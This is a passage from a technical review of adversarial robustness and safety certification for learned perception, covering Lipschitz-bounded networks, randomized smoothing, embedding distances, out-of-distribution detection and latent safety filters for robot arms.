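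| Images | Limit | Network | Correct, unchanged | Correct, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | no defence | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | leader, from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | leader, from 2023 | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | AdvXL, 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed. In October 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) still gave 74% as the best result, from a network trained on 300 million generated images. According to a trend the paper cites, approaching the expected ceiling of about 90% would take roughly a billion times as much computation.

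Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on unchanged images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones, matching the designs as closely as possible. The robust networks were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unchanged images, depending on the benchmark.

All these figures come from attacks, so they are upper limits on the true robustness, and a better attack can lower them. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that Croce and Hein retested 49 published defences with AutoAttack. Accuracy under attack was lower than first reported for all but one, and more than 30 percentage points lower for eight. A later network seemed to set a CIFAR-10 record of 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, until a further attack reduced this to 73.10%.

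### How tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposed that the cause is simple arithmetic. A linear function multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If each input may change by at most ε, the sum rises most when every input with a positive weight goes up and every input with a negative weight goes down. The total shift is then

ε · Σ |wᵢ|.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three numbers each, or 3,072 inputs. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 8/255. Each input then shifts the output by only 0.0003, but together they shift it by

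3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

The output has changed from −0.4 to 0.56, although no single input has changed visibly. With the same weights, the output would shift by about 47 for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet.

Random changes mostly cancel out. If each input goes up or down by 8/255 at random, the output typically shifts by about 0.017, which is 55 times less than when all the changes push it in the same direction. An engineer who tests the function with random noise would therefore conclude that it is stable. Similarly, a rover that measures h only every 10 cm can miss a narrow crack.

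*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this explanation as generally accepted. But it assumes that a network is close to linear around each image, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the networks it examined were not. Those networks consist of many linear pieces. An image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the networks bent more in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The calculation still proves that a linear function with many inputs can have adversarial examples, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks have them.

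### The estimate changes, but the ledge does not

Suppose the robot near the ledge has a camera, and a network turns each image x into an estimate ĥ(x) of the safety function h. Someone changes the image slightly, and ĥ rises from −1 to 1. The ledge hasn't moved, and the robot's position and speed are the same, so h is still −1.

Adversarial examples show that a learned estimate ĥ can change greatly between two images of the same scene, which is evidence against trusting ĥ. They are not evidence against the claim that h changes by at most 2 per metre, because that claim is about the robot and the floor. If engineers measure h and the robot's position with instruments that don't have this weakness, certified radii in metres are as reliable as before.

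Making ĥ more stable doesn't change how sharply the true risk varies. If that risk jumps at the edge of an oily patch, a network whose output changes slowly must be wrong on at least one side of the edge.

### Why pixel distance is a poor guide to sameness

A small pixel distance between two images is neither sufficient nor necessary for the situations they show to be equally safe. One common measure is the *Euclidean distance*, the square root of the sum of all squared changes in color values. If a traffic light is so far away that it fills one pixel, switching it from pure red to pure green changes two color values by 1, a distance of about 1.4. Brightening a whole 224 × 224 image by 0.05 gives a distance of about 19, although it changes nothing that matters to a driver.

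One of the AdvXL tests allowed any change up to a Euclidean distance of 2. A network that never changed its answer within that distance would be flawed, because it would have to treat the red and green lights alike.

Measuring the largest change to any one number solves this case, since the light changes two numbers by the maximum of 1. But a pale cable against a bright sky may differ from the sky by less than 8/255, so the images with and without the cable count as close under this measure.

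Robustness to one kind of change also doesn't guarantee robustness to another. AdvXL trained its model only against changes of up to 4/255 per number, and the model's accuracy under attacks of that size was 71.0%. Its accuracy was 70.4% in the Euclidean test, but fell to 46.7% when the attack could change the numbers by a total of 75, which is enough to turn 75 of them from 0 to 1.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust networks see the same categories as people. They generated 1,008 images that two robust classifiers put in different categories, such as "lion" and "golden retriever", then asked 60 people to choose between the same two categories. Each of the four classifiers matched individual people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority choice of the other participants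 matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

The average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with any given choice. The result shows only that none of the four classifiers was much closer to people than the others. Tests on 17 other robust classifiers, which played no part in creating the images, give stronger evidence. These classifiers agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, whereas participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

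Text has a similar problem. Brau and colleagues describe certificates for language that measure distance by the number of edits. Deleting "not" from "do not touch the cable" takes very few edits but reverses the instruction.

### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

Engineers can prove that a network's answer is stable if they know its Lipschitz constant. Suppose the output g(x) is positive for "safe" and negative for "unsafe". Before the answer can switch, the output must change by its full size |g(x)|, called the *margin*. The margin takes the place of h in the certified radius h/L, so the answer stays the same within

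radius = margin / L.

If distance means the largest change to any input, the linear function above has L = Σ |wᵢ| = 30.72. A margin of 0.5 then gives a radius of 0.016, or about 4/255.

With more than two categories, the margin is the gap between the two highest scores. For Euclidean distance, Brau and colleagues give the radius as margin/(√2·L), where L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores. The √2 appears because one score can fall while the other rises.

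A large margin is little evidence of robustness unless L is also known. In an example by Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

It is hard to find an L that is both valid and small. A network passes its input through a series of layers, and multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid L for the whole network. With ten layers that can each double a distance, this bound is 1,024, even if the true value is much lower. Researchers therefore build each layer so that it can't increase distances. A common choice is an *orthogonal* layer, which only rotates or reflects its input. The product is then 1 however many layers there are, and researchers can concentrate on training the network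 to produce large margins.

This approach doesn't suit every kind of network. The standard attention layers in transformers, the design behind today's language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

The certificate can also fail because of a software error. A popular method for computing a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small. If the estimates for ten layers are each 5% too low, the radius is 67% too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found exploitable errors in one certification program. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, even though attacks succeeded within the certified distance.

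### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* produces a certificate for any classifier, even one whose L is unknown or infinite. It classifies many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. If two images are close, the distributions of their noisy copies largely overlap, so the votes can't differ much.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ, and the two most common answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂. The winning answer stays the same within a Euclidean distance of

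(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, a vote of 99% to 1% gives a radius of 1.16, and a vote of 80% to 20% gives 0.42.

This is again a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. The margin is the difference between the two converted probabilities. Brau and colleagues explain that, for any original classifier, this difference can change by at most 2/σ per unit of distance. More noise lowers this constant but also makes the images harder to classify.

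*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) addresses that problem by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification. The cleaned images can differ from real ones, so the method also trains the classifier on cases where the cleaning goes badly wrong.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks as the leading methods for Euclidean distance. The table compares the results of Hedayatnia and colleagues with those of the Lipschitz-bounded design in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). The last column is the share of test images that the network classified correctly with at least the stated radius.

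| Images | Method | Radius | Correct, unchanged | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | 1 | 79% | 64% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | 3 | 68% | 29% |

These radii are small. On CIFAR-10, a distance of 0.14 allows every number to change by about two-thirds of one brightness step. The attacks in the earlier table could change every number by eight steps, about 12 times as far. On ImageNet, ordinary accuracy is also far below the 91% reached by the best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison.

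Smoothing does much better than LipNeXt at a radius of 1, but its ImageNet figures come from only 100 test images, so the 64% could be off by about nine percentage points. Smoothing is also slow, because it classifies many noisy copies of each image. Hedayatnia and colleagues used 10,000 copies, so a camera that takes 30 images per second would need 300,000 classifications per second. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so the camera could produce a wrong one every 33 seconds on average. LipNeXt needs only one pass through the network, and its certificates don't depend on random sampling.

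### From a stable output to a safe machine

A certificate of this kind proves that an answer is stable but doesn't show that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that a network that confidently misclassifies an image keeps doing so throughout the certified radius.

To draw a conclusion about the robot's real safety, engineers need a second bound. Suppose the network's estimate is within e of the true h whenever the image is undisturbed, and a disturbance then moves the image by at most ε. If ĥ has Lipschitz constant L,

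h(s) ≥ ĥ(x') − L·ε − e,

where x' is the disturbed image. With ĥ(x') = 0.5, L = 1, ε = 0.1 and e = 0.1, the true h is at least 0.3. A Lipschitz-bounded network supplies L, but nothing in its design supplies e. Testing on known scenes gives an average error there, whereas the inequality needs a limit that also holds in unfamiliar scenes.

The same instability can affect machines that use networks to find objects. Brau and colleagues note that small disturbances can move or collapse the boxes that a detector draws around objects. A robot that steers by those boxes may then avoid an obstacle that isn't there or drive into a real one.

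A Lipschitz constant for the controller limits how much a disturbance to its input can change its output. Suppose a network turns images into speed commands, with a Lipschitz constant of 10 cm per second for each unit of Euclidean distance. A disturbance of 0.14 then changes the command by at most 1.4 cm per second at any moment. This change acts on the robot like the gusts on the two drones, so even a stable network is not enough if the robot itself amplifies small errors. If gaps between paths can grow exponentially at a rate of 1 per second, the robot may be about 2 metres off its path after five seconds.

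Such errors can also arise without an attacker. Brau and colleagues point out that disturbances like these rarely occur by chance, but a learning agent doesn't choose its actions at random. If it looks for actions with a high learned safety estimate, it may find those for which the estimate is wrong. A search can be effective even with little information. Reznik and colleagues used only the classifiers' outputs in theirs, and for every pair of robust classifiers they found images on which the two disagreed.

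### Learned perceptual distances

Since pixel distance is a poor guide to similarity, researchers often compare images by what a trained network computes from them, using measures such as Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS). Hedayatnia and colleagues used LPIPS alongside Euclidean distance to check how far their cleaned images were from the originals, but their certified radii use only Euclidean distance.

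A distance computed by a network can have adversarial examples. Suppose an encoder has Lipschitz constant L, and the embedding of a dangerous scene is 0.5 from that of the nearest scene known to be safe. By the triangle inequality, a disturbance of size ε can reduce this distance by at most L·ε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the measured distance is still at least 0.4. With L = 100, it could be zero, and the distance would then not distinguish the dangerous scene from one that engineers had already tested.

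Building the encoder from Lipschitz-bounded layers prevents this by stopping small changes to an image from having large effects on its embedding, but it doesn't keep the embeddings of safe and dangerous scenes apart. An encoder that maps every image to the same point has a Lipschitz constant of L = 0, so no disturbance can change the distances between its embeddings, but those distances are all zero.

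## Can a safe and a dangerous situation have nearly the same embedding?

Most encoders discard part of what the camera records. If an encoder discards the difference between a safe state and a dangerous one, the two get nearly the same embedding, and a guarantee based on distances between embeddings that covers the safe state also covers the dangerous one.

### The condition an embedding must meet

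Let φ(s) be the embedding of what the system observes in state s, and let ‖φ(s) − φ(s')‖ be the Euclidean distance between two embeddings. The basic step works with this distance if there is a finite constant K such that, for all states,

|h(s) − h(s')| ≤ K·‖φ(s) − φ(s')‖.

K, the Lipschitz constant of the safety margin h with respect to embedding distance, replaces L, so the certified radius in embedding space is h/K. Suppose a safe state has h = 1, a dangerous state has h = −1, and their embeddings are 0.01 apart. Then K is at least 200, and the certified radius around the safe state is at most 0.005. If the two embeddings are identical, no finite K exists.

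Sometimes no encoder can meet the condition. A single photograph doesn't show how fast the robot is rolling towards the ledge, so a slow robot and a fast one at the same spot produce the same image and the same embedding.

The Lipschitz-bounded encoders meet a different condition, which is that a small change to the image x moves the embedding only a little:

‖φ(x) − φ(x')‖ ≤ L·‖x − x'‖.

Neither condition implies the other. Suppose the robot's encoder receives a short video, which does show speed:

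- **Stable but unsafe.** One encoder outputs only the distance to the edge, and this output changes slowly with the video. It meets the second condition but not the first, because h also depends on speed.
- **Unstable but safe.** Another encoder outputs h itself and a second number that jumps from 0 to 100 when one pixel passes half brightness. It meets the first condition with K = 1 but not the second.

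The unstable encoder may place a familiar scene far from its earlier embedding, so the robot stops or asks for help unnecessarily. With the stable encoder, a robot can be certified as safe when it is about to go over the edge.

### Networks that ignore what matters

Image classifiers often ignore differences that are obvious to people. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call this *excessive invariance* in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built a classifier that can run backwards, so each output corresponds to exactly one image. One part of the output is a list of 1,000 scores, one per ImageNet category, and the classifier's answer depends only on these. The rest contains all the other information about the image.

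Researchers took an invertible image classifier, combined its class scores for one image with the rest of its output for another, and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second image, but the network gave them exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. The classifier's error rate of 29.5% was similar to that of standard networks, and a search found the same weakness in an ordinary network.

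High accuracy doesn't rule this out. Jacobsen and colleagues also trained a network to tell which of two spheres a point was on, where the spheres were in 100 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 10. The network reached 100% accuracy, but they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its answer.

They attribute the problem partly to the usual training objective, which rewards correct labels and gives the network no reason to use more features once a few are enough. To fix this, they train a second network to guess the category from the outputs other than the category scores, and train the first network to prevent it from succeeding. This pushes information about the category into the category scores, but it doesn't protect information that the labels leave out, such as whether a ladder is leaning.

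Making a network more stable can make excessive invariance worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied a network that reads handwritten digits. The network was proven to give 87% of test images their original label even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then altered images within this limit to try to make them show a different digit. People saw a different digit in 37% of the images altered by a program and 88% of those altered by a person. The network agreed with people on only 60% and 12% of these images, respectively, so it was wrong about almost all the images in which people saw a different digit.

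Pixel distance is a poor measure of difference in meaning. A network that ignores only very small pixel changes may misclassify a 3 that is shifted sideways, but one that ignores larger changes will confuse a 3 with a 5 that differs from it by only 20 pixels.

A better distance would put any two images of the same digit closer together than two images of different digits. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone with it could classify a new image by finding the nearest labelled example. An agent that asks for help when no stored state is close enough needs a distance that meets a similarly demanding requirement.

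### Feature collapse

An encoder can also give an unfamiliar kind of input nearly the same embedding as a familiar one, which is called *feature collapse*. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The embeddings of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, because the training task didn't require the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

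Li and colleagues then tested whether a detector could tell from the dogs' embeddings that they were unfamiliar. They measured its performance by *AUROC*, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the detector scored 0.537.

Collapse can also happen within a category. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) relates this to *neural collapse*, the tendency of classifiers to give all inputs of one category nearly the same embedding. If the category is "bag", an upright bag and one that is about to spill may get nearly the same embedding.

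Some training objectives encourage collapse, where different inputs get nearly the same embedding. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) explains why this happens when an encoder is trained together with a Gaussian process. Training lowers the determinant of the matrix of kernel values between the training inputs. For two inputs whose embeddings have a kernel value of k, the determinant is 1 − k², which is smallest when k = 1 and the embeddings coincide.

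Lowering the encoder's Lipschitz constant L doesn't solve the problem. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argues that this can increase collapse, because a function with a smaller L gives outputs that cluster more tightly around their average. Training the encoder so that a second network can reconstruct the image from the embedding doesn't solve it either. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that some features can still collapse completely. A likely reason is that the reconstruction error averages over all pixels, so a cable that covers 20 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image barely affects it.

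### Networks that bound distances from both sides

*Distance-aware* networks aim to prevent collapse and instability together. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, require that for any two inputs

L₁·d(x, x') ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x')‖ ≤ L₂·d(x, x'),

with L₁ above zero and L₂ finite. The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound keeps the embedding stable. Three well-known methods pursue this goal:

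- **DUQ** learns a central embedding for each category and measures how far a new input is from the nearest one. During training, it penalizes the encoder for reacting too weakly or too strongly to changes in the input.
- **SNGP**, the method of Liu and colleagues, limits how much each layer can stretch distances. It replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training embeddings.
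- **DDU**, which Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, limits the layers in the same way but trains an ordinary classifier. Afterwards, it fits a normal distribution to the embeddings of each category and treats inputs with a low density as unfamiliar.

SNGP and DDU use *residual* layers, which compute x + g(x). If g has a Lipschitz constant c below 1, each layer multiplies the distance between two inputs by at least 1 − c and at most 1 + c. With c = 0.5 and ten such layers, the lower bound L₁ is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and the upper bound L₂ is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

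If h has a Lipschitz constant L under the input distance d, the embedding meets the safety condition with K = L/L₁. For L = 2, K is about 2,000. But this K never certifies a state that d would not certify. To certify s', the engineers need K·‖φ(s) − φ(s')‖ ≤ h(s). The embedding distance is at least L₁·d(s, s'), so L·d(s, s') is also at most h(s). The network therefore can't make up for a poor choice of d. If d is pixel distance, adding a pale cable against a bright sky still barely changes d.

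Liu and colleagues assume a meaningful distance between inputs. They argue that the two bounds usually lead a network to preserve this distance rather than pixel distance, because the upper bound stops meaningless pixel changes from having large effects. But Tramèr and colleagues' digits show that a network can resist pixel changes and still miss a change in meaning.

The lower bound also fails for most image networks. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that no function that outputs fewer numbers than it receives can satisfy both bounds for all inputs. A 224 × 224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers, and an embedding may contain only 1,024. The argument for residual layers also requires c below 1, but engineers usually allow c between 3 and 6 because this works better in practice.

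This theorem concerns all possible images. If only a robot's position and speed vary, its images differ in just two ways, and the theorem doesn't rule out a two-sided bound for them. The engineers would have to prove such a bound separately.

Smith and colleagues prove a partial lower bound. Image networks shrink an image by dropping pixels, which erases fine stripes but preserves broad shapes. The network preserves a share of the difference between two images if they differ mainly in broad patterns, this stays true inside the network, and c is below 1. With c below 1, they found no violations of the bound among small pictures of clothing, but the condition about broad patterns held for only about a fifth to a half of the data inside the network. A deliberate search did find very different images with nearly the same embedding. Thin cables are fine detail, so the bound may not cover them.

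Mukhoti and colleagues compared the methods on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows how well each network recognized images from three other collections as unfamiliar, measured by AUROC.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, using its confidence | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
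| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Five ordinary networks combined | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU performs about as well as an ensemble of five networks and uses less compute. But when a familiar CIFAR-100 image is paired with an unfamiliar image, DDU rates the unfamiliar one as more familiar about 9% of the time.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs by distance

Engineers can measure novelty in embedding space without changing the network. One simple score is the distance to the nearest training embedding. Another is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which takes into account how much embeddings usually vary in each direction. If μ is the average embedding of a category and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes the usual variation, the squared distance is

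(φ(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ).

The detector uses the smallest Mahalanobis distance over all categories. Suppose an embedding has two independent coordinates with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. Shifting the first coordinate by 1 adds only 0.01 to the squared distance, while shifting the second by 1 adds 100.

Nearest-neighbour distance can miss the shift in the second coordinate because the shift is small compared with the ordinary variation in the first. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves that this method separates familiar and unfamiliar inputs poorly when they differ mainly in directions where the training data barely vary. Mahalanobis distance should help, but software often adds a constant to the variances to keep the calculation stable. If the constant is 1, the second coordinate's contribution falls from 100 to about 1.

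How often a detector accepts unfamiliar images also depends on the network that produces the embeddings. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images. With one network, it also accepted 58.2% of unfamiliar images, compared with 31.3% for another network that was slightly worse at classification. The first network's embeddings varied in length far more than the method assumes, and images with short embeddings passed as familiar whatever they showed. Plain black or single-colour images often have short embeddings, so a detector might accept the view from a covered camera. Scaling all embeddings to the same length improved results across 44 networks, but the best detector still accepted 18.4% of unfamiliar images.

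Distance-based detection works best when unfamiliar inputs are very different from familiar ones. In *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), nearest-neighbour distance separated textures and faces from familiar images almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.999. Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.483 on images from CIFAR-10, because they show vehicles and animals similar to those in CIFAR-100, the familiar dataset. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports the same pattern and attributes part of it to unusual training examples, which can be nearer to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones.

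The *Tippett-minimum* paper also found that DINOv2, a widely used encoder, gave corrupted images nearly the same embeddings as clean ones. This is harmless if the controller uses only those embeddings and acts safely on them. If the controller uses the raw image, the detector may give no warning that the image is corrupted.

A detector may also stop working in a new place. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested detectors of unusual events in surveillance video. On a different dataset, the score fell from 0.707 to 0.505 for nearest-neighbour distance and from 0.704 to 0.497 for Mahalanobis distance. The similar drops suggest that the embeddings caused the problem, because they mainly recorded what a particular scene looked like.

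Results for robots are more encouraging. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) recommends Mahalanobis distance as a default for detecting when a robot is failing at a task, partly because it needs no extra training. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), the same measure caught every unfamiliar case but tended to overfit the data used to set its threshold.

Li and colleagues argue that better distance formulas can't fully solve the problem. They trained a simple classifier on the embeddings of both familiar and unfamiliar images, and it still couldn't separate the harder sets. Using only the most informative directions in the embedding space raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one kind of unfamiliar image worked poorly for others, and engineers don't know in advance which kind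 a machine will encounter.

Novelty also differs from danger. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that embedding-based methods were better than a network's own confidence at recognizing unfamiliar medical images but worse at predicting its mistakes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes inputs that the model hasn't learned from those outside the conditions the system was designed for. For a self-driving car built for Europe, a rare European road sign may be in the first group, while a Chinese sign is in the second. A ledge that the robot has seen many times is in neither group but is still dangerous.

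### A safety check that measures distance from danger

In *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Doan, Le and Ta (2025) compare new states with known dangers instead of familiar data. Their agent must cross a small grid without stepping into lava. They train an encoder to place safe states at least √10 (about 3.2) from unsafe ones. If it did so for every pair, a safety function equal to 1 for safe states and −1 for unsafe ones would meet the embedding condition with K = 2/√10 (about 0.63), but training only encourages this separation for the pairs it samples.

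The agent stores up to 100 embeddings of unsafe states. At each step, it samples ten of them and computes their average distance from the current state's embedding. If the average is below 2.5, a second check usually replaces risky actions. Otherwise, the agent takes its chosen action without the second check.

The average distance can be large even when the current embedding exactly matches a stored dangerous one. If five of the ten embeddings are identical to the current one and the other five are 8 away, the average is 4, and the agent treats the state as safe. Using the smallest distance would fix this case, but the agent would still treat a new kind of danger as safe if it is far from every stored one. An agent that asks for help when it is far from safe precedents would stop in that situation.

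In the tests, the agent violated safety less often than agents with no safety check, but more often than an agent that ran the second check in every state. The agent that always ran the second check never reached the goal. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

### Commands and other text

Distances between text embeddings can also serve as a safety check. *Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (Takubo, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets an operator use plain English to direct a spacecraft near another one. The system supports six kinds of manoeuvre. It averages the embeddings of the words in a command and computes the Mahalanobis distance from that average to each kind. If the smallest distance exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the command.

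The test mixed 2,000 new commands for supported manoeuvres with commands from 200 templates for two unsupported manoeuvres, colliding with the target and grasping it to stop its spin. The system rejected all the unsupported commands and classified almost all the supported ones correctly. But the unsupported manoeuvres were quite different from the supported ones. A harder test would change "while maintaining a safe relative orbit" to "without maintaining a safe relative orbit". Besides this check, an optimizer enforces a 25-metre exclusion zone around the target.

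Averaging word embeddings gives a single word little influence. If a command has 15 words and someone adds "not", the average moves only one-sixteenth of the way towards the embedding of "not". The encoder can also change the other words' embeddings in response, but it isn't guaranteed to. Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme tested this in *NevIR* (2023) by having search models rank two documents that differed only by a negation. Most models did no better than random ranking, and those that compare separate embeddings of the query and the document were among the worst.

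Proofs about text classifiers face a related problem. Verification software can prove that a classifier gives the same answer throughout a region of embedding space, but the region may include sentences with different meanings. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) calls this mismatch between geometry and meaning the *embedding gap*. Suppose a medical chatbot must recognize requests for urgent advice, and engineers prove that it does so throughout a region around "I took too many pills". If "I did not take too many pills" is also in the region, the proof guarantees the wrong answer for it. A smaller region might exclude that sentence but might also exclude rewordings of the original that the proof was meant to cover.

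Text systems often use *cosine similarity*, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that cosine similarity can depend on an arbitrary scaling of the coordinates. The paper studies linear models of the kind used in recommendation systems. These predict a user's interest in an item by multiplying the matching coordinates of their embeddings and adding the results. Multiplying one coordinate of every item by 10 and dividing the same coordinate of every user by 10 leaves all predictions unchanged, but it can change the cosine similarity between two items.

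Rescaling the coordinates of an embedding can completely change the similarity between items. Two items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Multiplying their first coordinates by 10 raises it to 0.98, and dividing them by 10 instead lowers it to −0.98. With one common training objective, nothing determines which of these scalings the model ends up with. Another objective fixes the scaling, but not according to what matters for safety.

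Rescaling coordinates also changes Euclidean distances, and therefore K, but it can make a finite K infinite only by removing a coordinate. Cosine similarity can lose information even without rescaling. If the direction of an embedding represents the type of hazard and its length represents the severity, a small spill and a large one have a cosine similarity of 1.

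## Can a safety filter work on a learned representation?

Engineers sometimes have only embeddings to work with, because they can't write down the full state of something like an open bag of sweets in a robot's gripper. A *latent safety filter* works from these embeddings. It lets the robot's ordinary controller act while a learned safety value stays high enough, and otherwise replaces the controller's action.

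### From camera images to a safety value

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such a filter for a robot arm that handles an open bag of Skittles. It has four parts:

1. **Encoder.** An existing image network, DINOv2, describes each of 256 patches of a camera image by 384 numbers. Together these form the embedding z.
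2. **World model.** A second network predicts the next embedding from recent embeddings and an action. It learned from 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 showed random movements and 150 showed deliberate spills.
3. **Failure classifier.** A small network, trained on images that people labelled by hand, gives each embedding a number h(z), which should be negative once Skittles have spilled.
4. **Safety value.** V(z) is the worst future margin under the best actions, as in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, but with embeddings in place of states and the world model's predictions in place of the true dynamics.

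Computing V exactly is infeasible with so many numbers, so a learning agent approximates it by training inside the world model. The agent also learns a fallback policy meant to keep V high.

Before each action, the filter predicts the next embedding. If V at that embedding is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it follows the fallback policy.

The filter needs V because the classifier often detects a failure too late. In one simulated run, an arm reached for a green block between two red ones and knocked the red ones over. The classifier flagged only the last image, at step 28, when the red blocks had already fallen. V was negative by step 14, when they began to tip.

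Nakamura and colleagues checked V on a simulated car that must avoid an obstacle, because they could compute the true answer for that problem. The filter classified 97.6% of states correctly from images and the car's heading, compared with 98.0% for the same method given the true state. It wrongly classified only 0.3% of states as safe.

One policy tested on the real arm had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag to lift the bag by its closed end. Without the filter, it spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled them in 4, losing a single Skittle in 3 of those. A well-trained policy lost one Skittle in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter didn't interfere with it.

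The filter also prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed with bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder gave the different bags similar embeddings, while the world model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. If so, the small distance between embeddings was evidence that the bags looked alike, but not that they would behave alike when lifted.

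The paper states that the filter has no formal guarantee. The world model, the classifier and V can all be wrong, and no theorem bounds their combined error.

### When the world model is wrong

A world model can be wrong about situations it has never seen. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a world model trained on data in which a simulated car never entered a forbidden area. The model predicted that a car in that area would move out of it to a safe place, so a filter that relies on this prediction lets the car drive in.

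The predicted embedding looks perfectly familiar, so a novelty detector that examines it finds nothing unusual. Seo and colleagues instead measure how unfamiliar the step itself is. They train several networks to predict the next embedding from the current one and the action, and measure how much the networks disagree, leaving out the randomness that they all expect. If the disagreement u exceeds a threshold ε, the filter treats the step as a failure. The safety function becomes

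min{h(z), κ·(ε − u)},

where κ is a positive scaling factor. The fallback policy then steers away from unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers.

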